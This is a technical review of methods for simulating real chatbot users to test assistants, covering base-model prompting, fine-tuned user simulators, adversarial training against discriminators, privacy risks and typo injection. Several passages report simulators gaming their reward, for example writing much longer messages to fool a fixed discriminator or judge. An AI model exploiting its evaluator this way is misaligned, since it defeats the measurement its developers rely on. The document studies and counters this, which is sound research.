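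The cleanest test would give the same 64 pairs to Llama 3.1 405B Base and to its own assistant version. Kang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with smaller models, testing seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters against the assistant versions built from them. Each base model therefore had the same size and original training text as its assistant version. Each model wrote the next user message in a real conversation. The base models scored 0.95 or more on MAUVE, while the assistant versions scored substantially lower, by amounts that varied from model to model. The assistant versions also wrote less varied messages when given the same conversation several times.

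In DialOp, a person with a private list of wishes plans a trip with a helper. In one dialogue, the list had ten items, including a preference for outdoor seating because of COVID, and the helper opened by asking how the person was. The real person and the base model each said they were fine and thanked the helper. The assistant model answered, explained that it was in town for the day, and asked for "COVID friendly" places with outdoor seating. On average, assistant models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and people 0.9.

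This and the detector results of Anand and colleagues make assistant training a likely cause of much of the gap, but the size of its effect is unclear. Kang and colleagues tested replies within a conversation, where the model has already seen how the user writes, while the Fellows tested single prompts. A larger model might also make better use of 64 examples, whatever its training.

### How generation goes wrong

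The most frequent complaint about base models is that they drift. Given a description of a user who wants help with a deposit, the model may write a message about mortgages, or start with the deposit and then change the subject. Kang and colleagues report that base models sometimes produce text from another domain and stray from the user's aims in long conversations. A judge model can catch a message on the wrong subject fairly easily, but slow drift is harder to detect because each message may look reasonable after the one before it.

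Without a good prompt, a base model can write very poor user messages. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) tested the base version of Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A judge model scored whether each simulated message carried out the intent, fitted the conversation and contained suitable information. The base model scored 24.9 without a directive for the message and only 28.5 with one, while Google's assistant model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.2. On a second score, for how authentic the user seemed, the base model got 26.0 and Gemini got 89.3.

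The first result is a good reason for caution about small base models. The second is hard to reconcile with the finding that detectors recognised nearly all messages from prompted assistants. The judge had no access to what the real user had written, and its criteria for authenticity included consistency with a profile. On that criterion, a coherent message in an assistant's style could score higher than an incoherent one in a human style.

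Another failure is a message that contains its own answer. A question in the training text often has a reply beneath it, so the base model may write "how long do i boil eggs", start a new line and explain how long. Ending each example with the stop marker makes this less likely. These drafts are usually too long and change tone halfway, with complete sentences after a careless first line. Discarding them is better than cutting them at the line break, which would save some but also damage real multi-line messages.

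Base models also copy text, both from the examples in the prompt and from their training data. Testers can easily detect copied examples by searching each draft for runs of seven words that also appear in the prompt, much as Naous and colleagues checked for overlap between their training and test messages. Even their fine-tuned model sometimes repeated an earlier message or the intent word for word, so they discarded and regenerated those messages. Text memorised during training is a worse problem. A draft that matches a WildChat message outside the prompt looks realistic because a person wrote it, but it adds nothing new to the test, and the target model may have seen it too. Searching the public collections will find some of these copies, but not text memorised from elsewhere.

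The poor results on coding prompts seem to have a different cause. The drafts can be fluent and believable as messages to a chatbot, yet unlike what people type to a program that already has their files open. This is probably because the WildChat users in the examples were writing to a chatbot that couldn't open a file, whereas someone using a coding agent can write "same bug in the other test" and expect it to look. A lack of programmers among the examples is a less likely explanation, since many WildChat users seem to have worked in IT. Replacing the 64 examples with coding prompts is the obvious remedy and takes far less data than fine-tuning, but the Fellows kept their generators as they were, so their results don't show how well it works.

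Finally, base models often write messages that show more knowledge than the simulated user would have. Kang and colleagues point out that a model trained on encyclopaedias and textbooks has trouble writing as someone who hasn't read them. It can produce typical human mistakes and wrong methods, but usually less often than people do. A test of how an assistant handles misconceptions may therefore need to include the mistake in the description given to the base model.

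### The perplexity puzzle

Naous and colleagues found that base models are worse at predicting real users' messages, though they should be better if they are closer to real users. The full results for models without fine-tuning on users' messages follow, where lower figures are better.

| Model | WildChat, no intent | WildChat, with intent | PRISM, no intent | PRISM, with intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
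| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 37.7 | 29.1 | 84.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant | 26.1 | 16.1 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.3 | 48.1 | 90.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 26.2 | 21.4 | 40.3 | 36.3 |

The base models do worse in every column, but the 8B base model also does far worse than the 1B one on WildChat, with a perplexity of 98.3 against 37.7 without an intent. Larger models normally predict ordinary text better, so the figures must reflect something besides knowledge of how people write. Adding an intent, which is a sentence or two of plain English, halves the 8B base model's perplexity but lowers its assistant version's by less than a fifth. This would make sense if the base model had little indication of what kind of text to predict without the intent.

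An unfamiliar chat format could have worsened the untuned base models' results. Naous and colleagues don't state how they presented the conversations to these models. For the user models they trained, they put Llama's chat markers before each message, and base models have had little or no chance to learn those markers. By contrast, they tried several prompts for the assistants and used the best one.

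Low probabilities at the start of a message can't account for the gap, however. The difference between 48.1 and 21.4 amounts to 0.81 in the average log-probability per token. To produce it in a 20-token message, the first token alone would have to be about ten million times less probable, and in a longer message the factor would be even larger. If the format caused the gap, it must have disturbed the model's predictions throughout the message. That could happen, because the markers stay in the input and affect every later token, but nobody has shown that it did.

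Kang gave base models the conversation as plain text, and they performed better. The figures below are perplexities on human messages, again converted from log-probabilities.

| Corpus | Mistral, base | Mistral, assistant | Qwen3-14B, base | Qwen3-14B, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Reddit | 10.7 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 86.0 |
| DialOp | 10.9 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 144.0 |

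This time the assistants may have been at a disadvantage, because they had to continue a transcript after an instruction to simulate the user, which is an odd format for them. Qwen3-14B's assistant version is also trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, so it would assign a very low probability to a human message with no reasoning in front of it. Its huge perplexities may reflect that training more than its ability to predict what users write. The Mistral pair is probably the fairer comparison, and its assistant's perplexity was only 13% to 30% higher than the base model's.

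The two studies also used different messages. Kang's models always saw at least one earlier turn from each side, while Naous and colleagues included opening messages, where a model has no sample of the user's writing. An unfamiliar format is the best explanation so far for the Llama results, but testing it directly would require presenting the same WildChat messages to both versions of one model, in plain text and in the chat format, and reporting opening messages separately. For generation, a base model should get plain text without chat markers.

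### How "base" are recent base models?

The argument for base models assumes that people wrote most of their training text. Kang and colleagues say that people wrote the "vast majority" of it, but they also call the collections "poorly characterized". Naous and colleagues say only that a majority could be human-written. A base model trained on recent web pages will have been trained on a good deal of chatbot output, and its developer may have added machine-written questions and answers on purpose. It still counts as a base model because the training task is the same.

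Chatbot text in the training data does not necessarily make a base model worse at simulating users. When people publish their conversations with an assistant, they include their own messages, which a simulator should learn from. Instruction data written by other models is more worrying because the user messages are machine-written too, and their tidy, complete requests would teach a base model the style that testers are trying to avoid.

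The experiments suggest that the damage has been limited so far. In the study by Anand and colleagues, detectors seldom flagged the base models' texts. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the base version of Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, predicted users' messages about as well as the Mistral base model. Neither result shows what the training text contained or rules out that a model trained on cleaner text would do better.

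An older model such as davinci-002, trained before developers used other models' output as training data, offers a rough control. If it writes noticeably messier requests than a recent base model given the same examples, machine-written text in the recent model's training data may be the reason, although the models differ in many other ways. The older model would be a poor choice for the test itself, because its training data doesn't cover coding agents or most of the other products that people now ask assistants about. Testers can also check a recent base model directly by comparing its perplexity on real users' messages with its perplexity on requests written by an assistant, and by looking at what it writes after the word "Prompt:" when given only two or three examples. If those messages keep opening with "Could you please", the model probably learned to imitate users largely from machine-written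 text.

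## Fine-tuning a model on real users' messages

Unlike prompting with 64 examples, fine-tuning changes the base model itself by training it further on hundreds of thousands of real conversations. The resulting *user language model* predicts what a user writes next without needing examples in its input. It also learns how people follow up and when they end the conversation, which it couldn't learn from a prompt containing only opening messages.

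### Flipping the dialogue

Developers train an assistant model on conversations by having it predict the assistant's replies. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the user's messages, which they called "flipping the dialogue". In one of their sample conversations, someone asked a chatbot "does allertine cause weight gain", then "do antihistamines cause weight gain", then "how much weight can i lose by cutting sugar for 40 days", and left after the third answer.

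First, an assistant model reads the conversation and writes an intent. In this example, the intent is that the user wants to know about ways to lose weight and how certain medicines affect weight loss. It doesn't mention allertine, sugar or the 40 days.

A program then cuts the conversation into training samples. A conversation with K user messages gives K + 1 samples, one for each message and one for the ending, so this conversation gives four:

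| Sample | What the model receives | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intent | does allertine cause weight gain |
| 2 | The intent, the first question and its answer | do antihistamines cause weight gain |
| 3 | The intent, the first two questions and their answers | how much weight can i lose by cutting sugar for 40 days |
| 4 | The intent and the whole conversation | A token that ends the conversation |

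People seldom say goodbye to a chatbot, so the model needs a special token to mark the end of a conversation. Naous and colleagues added one to the model's vocabulary and trained the model to output it after the assistant's last answer. Logs don't record why someone stopped writing, so the token is the same whether the person got what they needed or gave up, and the model learns only when people leave.

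Training adjusts the model to make the text in the right-hand column more probable. It does this by lowering the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | intent, conversation so far, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the N tokens in the right-hand column. The chatbot's answers are part of the input, since a follow-up makes little sense without them, but they don't count towards the loss. If they did, much of the training would teach the model to write like ChatGPT. In the fourth sample, raising the probability of the ending token from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the loss from about 1.6 to about 0.7.

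The exponential of this loss is the perplexity on the same text. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to have low perplexity on users' messages, which makes perplexity a less independent test of the fine-tuned model than, for example, an AI-text detector.

### How much the intent should reveal

As in many-shot prompting, the intent has to state the user's general aim without supplying every detail. If the intent above had named allertine, antihistamines and 40 days without sugar, the model could have predicted the user's messages most easily by copying those words. After training on enough such samples, it would copy whatever a tester gave it. Given only the general aim, the model has to learn which details people mention and how they word them.

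To see whether intents matter during training, Naous and colleagues also trained models without them. These models still predicted messages better when given an intent during testing, but the models trained with intents benefited more. Gul and colleagues later changed how intents are written by showing the intent-writing model only the user's messages, so that the chatbot's answers couldn't influence its description of what the user wanted.

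A user language model also invents details that its intent leaves out. In 44% of the coding and maths conversations that Naous and colleagues simulated, their model added a demand that wasn't in the task, such as a particular function name or a ban on a built-in command. Microsoft, which released the model, recommends making the intent as specific as possible to limit this. But the model was trained on general intents, so a very specific one is unlike its training data and gives it more text to copy. The right amount of detail probably depends on the task, and a tester can find it by comparing a few dozen messages generated from both kinds of intent.

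### UserLM-8b

Naous and colleagues split their de-duplicated WildChat conversations by user, so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and the test data. They used 343,951 conversations for training, which gave 1,047,930 samples, or about three per conversation. They then trained the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B to make UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b. Training the larger model took 227 hours on four graphics cards, which a university group could manage.

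On the WildChat test conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 5.6 without an intent and 4.3 with one. UserLM-1b had 8.3 and 7.8. The best Llama model without this training had a perplexity of 16.1 with an intent. The test conversations averaged 7.6 samples each, far more than the training conversations, perhaps because a few prolific users ended up in the test set. Later messages are probably easier to predict than opening ones, so the extra samples may have lowered every model's perplexity on WildChat.

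PRISM is a harder test because none of its conversations were in the training data and its participants were paid to discuss values and controversies. UserLM-8b's perplexity there was 14.9 without an intent and 7.4 with one, compared with 20.8 with an intent for the best Llama model without this fine-tuning. Some of the improvement over the base models may come from learning the chat format, but that doesn't explain the lead over the assistant versions of Llama, which had already been trained on it. The lead was largest on opening messages, when a model has no earlier message to imitate.

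The table of results for the tests on which prompted assistants did badly includes USP-8b, an earlier simulator that other researchers fine-tuned from the base version of Llama 3 8B on 94,874 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It also includes a second version of UserLM-8b that started from an assistant model.

| Simulator | Variety of wording | Overlap with the intent | Ended at the right point (F1) | Pangram's human score | Stayed in the user's role | Kept to the question |
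|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USP-8b | 94.4 | 6.3 | 21.3 | 77.7 | 98.1 | 97.6 |
| UserLM-1b | 90.9 | 3.1 | 56.8 | 79.0 | 91.3 | 93.6 |
| UserLM-8b | 94.6 | 2.7 | 63.5 | 80.2 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| UserLM-8b, assistant start | 89.0 | 8.9 | 57.0 | 56.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Real users | 94.0 | 1.7 | – | 90.2 | – | – |

UserLM-8b's opening messages were as varied as real ones. Its Pangram score was ten points below real users', while no prompted assistant scored above 3.3. Its clearest advantage over USP-8b is in ending conversations. UserLM-8b was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of people leaving, while USP-8b was only instructed to end the conversation when its aim was met. USP-8b did slightly better on the two measures of staying in role and on topic.

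These scores describe the model without any filters. For the coding and maths simulations, Naous and colleagues found its unfiltered messages too poor to use. Many began with "I", "You" or "Here", so they blocked those words at the start of a message. They also prevented the model from ending the conversation and discarded any message with fewer than three words or more than 25, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem. Microsoft recommends adopting and adapting these filters. But with all of them applied, the simulated user can't end the conversation or send a message longer than 25 words, such as a pasted email, so the scores in the table no longer describe it.

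### Starting from a base model or an assistant

Naous and colleagues trained the base and assistant versions of the same Llama models on the same million samples of users' messages. On PRISM, the 8B model trained from the assistant version had a perplexity of 27.3, compared with 7.4 (or 14.9 without an intent) for the one trained from the base version. As the table shows, the model trained from the assistant version also copied more from the intent, and Pangram rated its messages much less human, so the training did not remove the assistant's style.

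At both sizes, however, the models fine-tuned from an assistant kept to their original question more often when the target model tried to change the subject. Naous and colleagues also expect models fine-tuned from a base model to be more prone to toxic language, since a base model has had no training to avoid harmful output. Whether that is a fault depends on the test, because some real users are abusive.

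Gul and colleagues nevertheless built UserLM-2.0 on an assistant model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They first fine-tuned it on users' messages, much as Naous and colleagues had done, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The intermediate model, UserLM-2.0-SFT, already passed as natural in 68.2% of conversations, compared with 50.2% for UserLM-8b. (A conversation passed if at least one of three detectors rated the user as probably real.)

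This doesn't show that the assistant start helped, because too many other things changed. UserLM-2.0-SFT used a newer version of Llama and 167,625 conversations from the larger WildChat release, all with at least two user messages. Most WildChat conversations end after a single exchange, so UserLM-8b was trained on relatively few long ones, but every test conversation was based on one with several messages. The test intents also came from the same process as UserLM-2.0-SFT's training intents.

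The newer data were also cleaner. Gul and colleagues removed conversations in which users had pasted an entire chat history into one message. They also removed every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, because one user had produced so many such conversations.

The comparison between the two UserLMs shows that an assistant model can be trained into a good user simulator. The experiment by Naous and colleagues is stronger evidence about which starting model is better, because it changed only the starting model. Starting from the base model worked better. Running the UserLM-2.0 recipe on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would show whether that advantage still holds with better data and reinforcement learning.

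### Staying on task

Fine-tuning makes messages more natural but not more complete. Gul and colleagues divided each task into *sub-goals*, the separate things the user wants. UserLM-8b's conversations conveyed 64% of them on average, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6-Luna, an assistant model prompted to play the user. However, detectors recognised nearly all of GPT-5.6-Luna's conversations as simulated. About 31% of UserLM-8b's messages conveyed no sub-goal, compared with 7% of real users' messages.

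The training loss helps explain this, because it rewards plausible next messages, and off-topic messages are often plausible. The loss doesn't measure whether the user has mentioned every requirement by the end of the conversation. Omitted requirements can make the assistant look worse than it is. If the simulated user never says that a list must be sorted, the assistant returns an unsorted list and the tester records a failure.

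UserLM-2.0's second stage of training addresses the problem by scoring whole conversations:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies the intent, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's replies, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of sub-goals that the user conveys, according to a judge model. Naturalness is 1 if a *discriminator*, a separate model trained to tell real users from simulated ones, gives the user a probability above 0.5 of being real, and 0 otherwise. Termination is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 if the user ends it too early and 0 if the user never ends it.

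Suppose a task has three sub-goals. A natural conversation that covers all three and then ends earns 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. A user who lists all three in a stiff opening message and then leaves earns 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. A user who sounds real but leaves after conveying only two earns 0.67 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.47. Copying the intent earns nothing, because the quality score is then zero and multiplies the rest of the reward. The simulator produces eight conversations for each intent, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

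As a side effect, the termination reward teaches the simulated user to stay until every sub-goal has come up, even if the first answer was useless. A real person might have left, so testers can't use this simulator to measure how often an assistant drives people away.

### The hidden intent and the retrained discriminator

If the simulator were given the list of sub-goals, it could score perfectly on coverage just by rephrasing them. Gul and colleagues therefore give it only a general intent and keep the list for the judge. To make the task possible, they first have a model extract detailed sub-goals from the real conversation, then rewrite them so that someone who knows only the general intent could meet them. In the weight-loss example, the hidden list might require the user to ask about a medicine, but it couldn't require them to name allertine.

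This design encourages variety but limits what testers can conclude from the coverage figures. A simulator that raises the right kinds of question may still misstate an exact specification, such as a function that must sort the numbers from 1 to 9 and reverse them. Testers who need exact requirements have to measure coverage on their own tasks.

The discriminator has 395 million parameters, compared with the simulator's 8 billion. It receives the intent and the user's messages, but not the assistant's replies. Early versions also received the replies and could separate real from simulated conversations perfectly, because the replies in the two sets came from different assistants.

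A small discriminator is easy to fool. When Gul and colleagues trained the simulator against a fixed one, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward in fewer than 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. For UserLM-2.0, they therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps of the 156-step run, using equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of these conversations came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in the run. The older conversations helped each new discriminator detect tricks the simulator had used before, so the simulator gained nothing by reusing them.

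This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which two models improve by competing with each other. Researchers first used it widely to generate images.

### How many conversations are usable

Gul and colleagues call a simulated conversation valid if it has none of the quality faults, the user ends it, it covers at least 80% of the sub-goals and it passes as natural. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8b and 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, SFTUser-14B, from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). Real conversations were valid 80.2% of the time, partly because the judge found quality faults in 12% of them, so a perfect simulator probably wouldn't score much higher.

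Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the threefold lead over SFTUser-14B. UserLM-2.0-SFT, which had the same data and starting model but no reinforcement learning, already reached 27.8%. Most of the gain from adding reinforcement learning came from staying on task. Coverage rose from 76% to 88%, and the share of conversations that the user ended rose from 63% to 83%, while the share that passed as natural rose only from 68.2% to 71.8%.

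Even that small rise depends on the rule that a conversation needs to fool only one detector. Pangram's average human score rose from 51% to 59%, but the score from a detector trained on the output of many simulators fell from 51% to 36%. Gul and colleagues trained a separate detector for each simulator, and these scored UserLM-2.0-SFT at 25% and UserLM-2.0 at 9%, compared with 96% for real users. Reinforcement learning seems to have left patterns that a detector can learn to recognise from enough examples.

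Validity also falls steeply as tasks become more complex:

| Sub-goals in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-2.0 | 91% | 74% | 50% | 32% | 37% | 24% | 13% |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 85% | 58% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| SFTUser-14B | 56% | 33% | 9% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Real users | 88% | 90% | 76% | 68% | 82% | 79% | 82% |

The small rise between four and five sub-goals, which also appears for real users, probably comes from the 80% threshold. A user with four sub-goals has to convey all of them, since three is only 75%, but a user with five can leave one out. The simulations also stopped after six user messages, which made the tasks with seven sub-goals harder than they would be for a real person with no such limit. The general decline is still clear, and on the most complex tasks a tester needs about eight UserLM-2.0 conversations to get a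 valid one.

Fine-tuned simulators are cheap to run, even when many of their conversations have to be discarded. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0, $0.16 with UserLM-8b and $2.14 with SFTUser-14B, compared with $20.89 for GPT-5.6-Luna and $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol. These estimates cover only the simulators, and the prices for the fine-tuned ones are inferred from those of similar models. A tester also has to pay for the target model's replies and for the judges that identify the valid conversations. Discarding the rest has another drawback, because the filter removes simulated users who leave things out, as some real users do.

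### When a naturalness reward does harm

Gul and colleagues repeated the training with other naturalness rewards. The results show how easily this part of the method can go wrong.

| Naturalness reward | Passed as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Judge model picks the real conversation out of two | 24.5% | 7.0% |
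| Judge model rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Discriminator trained only once | 11.3% | 7.8% |

All three alternatives did worse than having no naturalness reward. The simulator learned to produce more of whatever its evaluator scored too highly. With the fixed discriminator, it produced only a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns. With the judge models, its average message length grew to as much as 400 words.

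The other parts of the reward mattered as well. Without the coverage and termination rewards, 81.2% of conversations passed as natural but only 19.0% were valid, mainly because few ended. Coverage remained high, probably because the discriminator also received the intent and could learn that real users carry out their intents. Removing only the termination reward left 18.1% valid. All of these incomplete versions scored below the 27.8% the simulator had reached before reinforcement learning, so a developer who can't get all the rewards working may be better off skipping reinforcement learning.

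From these results, Gul and colleagues argue against using judge models to measure naturalness. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator with a judge's reward and made it more convincing. Their judge receives a person's earlier messages and two possible next ones, the real one and the simulator's. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be that person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

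r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

With the limit of 5, the simulator gets no extra credit for seeming much more human than the actual human, a form of cheating that Wang and colleagues had seen in early trials. They also penalised messages that were much longer or shorter than the real one.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message. On conversations from PRISM, people picked the simulator's message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for the same model before reinforcement learning. On Reddit discussions, the rate rose from 41% to 50%. The gain on PRISM is modest, since people were already close to chance before reinforcement learning, and a rate above 50% suggests the messages had become slightly more typical than real ones. Still, training on the judge's reward clearly didn't cause the damage that Gul and colleagues observed.

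Wang and colleagues used a judge with 397 billion parameters, while Gul and colleagues used one with 9 billion. When Gul and colleagues were choosing their judge's prompt, it correctly picked the real conversation only 71% of the time. The larger judge also had samples of the person's own writing, and the length penalty blocked the easiest way to exploit it. Wang and colleagues' simulator wrote single replies in real conversations, so it could not drift over several turns. Nobody has tested these differences separately. Together, the two studies are a reason to avoid small judges without safeguards, but not judge models in general.

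### Why adversarial training is hard to stabilise

The Anthropic Fellows also tried adversarial training, but it was unstable and never converged. They started with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a generator that wrote prompts from descriptions and a discriminator that tried to distinguish them from real WildChat prompts. The generator's reward was the log-probability that the discriminator assigned to its prompt being real, and both models were updated after every batch. The Fellows gave up quickly, partly because their other generators already seemed good enough, but they thought the method might work with more effort.

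Gul and colleagues used the same kind of reinforcement learning and the same starting model as the Fellows, so neither can fully explain the failure. But they fine-tuned their simulator on real messages first, so it could already fool a detector much of the time when reinforcement learning began. The Fellows' writer started as an ordinary assistant, whose style is easy to spot. Gul and colleagues also kept each discriminator fixed for 25 steps and trained the next one on both old and new conversations, while the Fellows' discriminator changed slightly with every batch. Either difference could explain the instability, but no experiment has tested them separately.

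A third group avoided the instability by changing the training method. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, built a simulator for testing Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on as many as 160,000 anonymised sessions with real users and then put it through three rounds of adversarial training. Their discriminator estimates, after each user message, the probability p that the session is real. The reward for message t is the change in the log-odds:

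rₜ = log( pₜ / (1 − pₜ) ) − log( pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁) )

If a message lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, its reward is −1.25. Scoring each message this way shows which one revealed that the user was simulated, which a single score for the whole conversation can't do. Zhu and colleagues take the two worst messages in a session, generate eight alternatives for each and rank them. They keep only pairs in which the better message makes the session look more real and the worse one makes it look less real. They then use direct preference optimisation to train the simulator to prefer the better message in each pair. Because the pairs stay fixed during a round, the simulator has less opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the discriminator. The next round starts with a new discriminator trained only on the latest simulator's sessions.

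After three rounds, simulated sessions were much harder for the discriminator to recognise, and the simulator had regained some of the variety of wording it lost in fine-tuning. But Zhu and colleagues had rich profiles and summaries of earlier sessions for each user, and the data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on it. The experiment shows that adversarial training can work in a narrow field with plenty of logs, but simulating everyone who might use a general chatbot is harder.

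### Private text in the training data

A fine-tuned simulator may repeat parts of the conversations it learned from, and Gul and colleagues warn that this can include private information. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published, but many people paste in emails or CVs about others who gave no such consent. The risk is greater when a company trains on its own logs, because most of that text has never been public. Removing names and phone numbers helps, but the events described in a mental health conversation can still identify the person.

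Specific intents can make the problem worse. A general intent fits thousands of conversations, so the model has many possible messages to draw on. But if a tester describes a user with a rare illness, a particular job and a dispute with a particular kind of employer, perhaps only one conversation in the training data fits, and the most probable message may be close to what that person wrote. Making intents specific helps prevent invented requirements, but it carries this risk when the training data are private.

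With many-shot prompting, the private messages are in the prompt, and a developer can delete one when its writer asks. Fine-tuning spreads the messages' influence across the model's parameters, so reliably removing one person's messages usually means retraining the model without them. If the developer has already released the model publicly, retraining doesn't change the copies other people have downloaded.

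Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by removing duplicates and limiting how many conversations each person contributes, since models memorise repeated text most easily. To check for leaks, they can search the simulator's output for long passages that also appear in the training data. They can also plant invented secrets, such as a fake account number, in the training data and test whether the model completes them. A stricter method, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can affect the model and adds random noise during training. This gives a mathematical privacy guarantee but tends to weaken rare patterns first, including the unusual misspellings and odd requests that make a simulator useful.

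Gul and colleagues also suggest training on synthetic conversations that remain natural. This would protect the original users only if the synthetic messages didn't repeat their private text. Generating these conversations also requires a simulator that already writes like real people, and that simulator would have to be trained on real users' messages.

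## Adding typos and other noise in controlled amounts

To measure the effect of typos alone, testers take clean prompts and alter them by rule. This adds *surface noise* (misspellings, missing punctuation, odd casing and other irregularities of form) in an amount the tester chooses. Testers can't ask a base model or a user language model for exactly two typos with everything else unchanged, so when an assistant scores low on messages from these models, the cause could be the typos, the wording or a missing detail.

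### The rules

The common rules are simple:

| Rule | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a neighbouring key | deposit | deposir |
| Swap two letters | deposit | depsoit |
| Drop a letter | deposit | depoit |
| Double a letter | deposit | depossit |
| Drop punctuation | won't | wont |
| Drop capitals | Leeds | leeds |

The program also has to choose which words to alter. MulTypo, a program from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the number of words by a chosen typo rate to get the number of typos. It then picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, because typos are more common in longer words. In "landlord wont give deposit back", the first typo has a 25% chance of landing in "landlord", 23% in "deposit" and 17% in each of the others. After each typo, MulTypo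 halves that word's selection weight, which spreads the typos out.

MulTypo is more likely to put typos later in a word. It swaps two neighbouring letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, since such swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. For example, it can turn "deposit" into "depsoit", because the right hand types the o and the left hand the s, but never into "deopsit", because the right hand types both the p and the o. It doesn't change numbers, so that a typo can't alter the answer to a sum.

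These details make English typos more believable. When people judged 15 sentences from each program, they rated an average of 10 of MulTypo's as natural, compared with about 5 from a program that ignored keyboard layout. In Arabic, MulTypo did no better than the simpler program.

Other rules imitate informal writing. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) first adds contractions and other marks of social-media style, then typos, then punctuation errors, all at an intensity between 0 and 1. Typos come after the style changes because a rule that turns "you" into "u" wouldn't match "yuo". The study treats an intensity of about 0.3 as closest to what users write, and 1 as an upper bound.

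### What a typo does to the tokens

A typo that a reader hardly notices can change the model's input considerably. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token but becomes two, "you" and "neg", when misspelled as "youneg". Instead of a token that appeared often in its training data in sentences about age, the model receives a common pronoun and an unrelated fragment, and has to infer the intended word from these and the context.

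How much a typo breaks up a word depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) compared tokenizers and found that typos tend to do more harm with those that keep whole words together. "Doctor" is one token for mBERT, an older multilingual model, but "doctro" becomes "doc" and "tro". A typo makes less difference when the tokenizer already splits most words into small pieces.

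Casing and punctuation can have the same effect. Rabe and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokens for "strawberry" depend heavily on capital letters, a leading space and the surrounding characters. A model has to learn that all these sequences stand for the same word. Its training data probably contains plenty of examples of common words in lower case, but far fewer of a rare drug name in capitals.

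A typo changes a word's letters, but it can also split the word into more tokens. To separate these effects, *Investigating Neurons and Heads* also split correctly spelled words into as many tokens as their misspelled versions. If a model handles "young" badly when the correctly spelled word is split into two tokens, the splitting itself is part of the problem. Most studies of assistants omit this control, so their results combine both effects.

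### How people's errors differ from random ones

The best evidence on typing errors comes from large copying tests. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which 37,370 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences on their phones. They left errors in 2.34% of characters, compared with 1.17% in an earlier study of physical keyboards. Of the phone errors, 56% were wrong letters, 33% were missing letters and 11% were extra letters. A program that adds letters as often as it replaces them therefore adds too many.

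If errors fell on characters independently, a character error rate of 2.34% would put a typo in about 11% of five-letter words, and a rate of 1.17% would put one in about 6%. The lowest rate in the main typo studies, 10% of words, is close to the rate people leave uncorrected when they copy text quickly on a phone. Rates of 40% and 70% are stress tests. Even 10% may be high for messages to a chatbot, since the 9% that WaLLM found on WhatsApp was a share of whole queries, not words.

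Errors also vary with the writer. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), a study of 168,000 typists, found that faster typists generally make fewer errors and that slower ones are especially likely to type a wrong letter. A program that gives every message the same typo rate won't reproduce the difference between careful and careless writers.

Autocorrect on phones can turn a misspelling into a correctly spelled but wrong word. The letter rules above aren't designed to produce such errors. Among the phone typists who used autocorrect, word prediction or swipe typing, software automatically corrected 8% of words. People who relied on autocorrect left about as many errors (2.4%) as those who used none of these aids (2.3%). They also typed faster, so they may have used the help to gain speed rather than reduce errors.

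The writer's language affects which errors are realistic. Keyboard layouts differ between languages, so different keys are neighbours, and some languages aren't typed with direct keypresses. People usually type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing from a list of characters, so a typical mistake is choosing the wrong one. MulTypo can't simulate this, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't cover touchscreens either. People writing in a second language also make errors of grammar and word choice that are unrelated to the keyboard.

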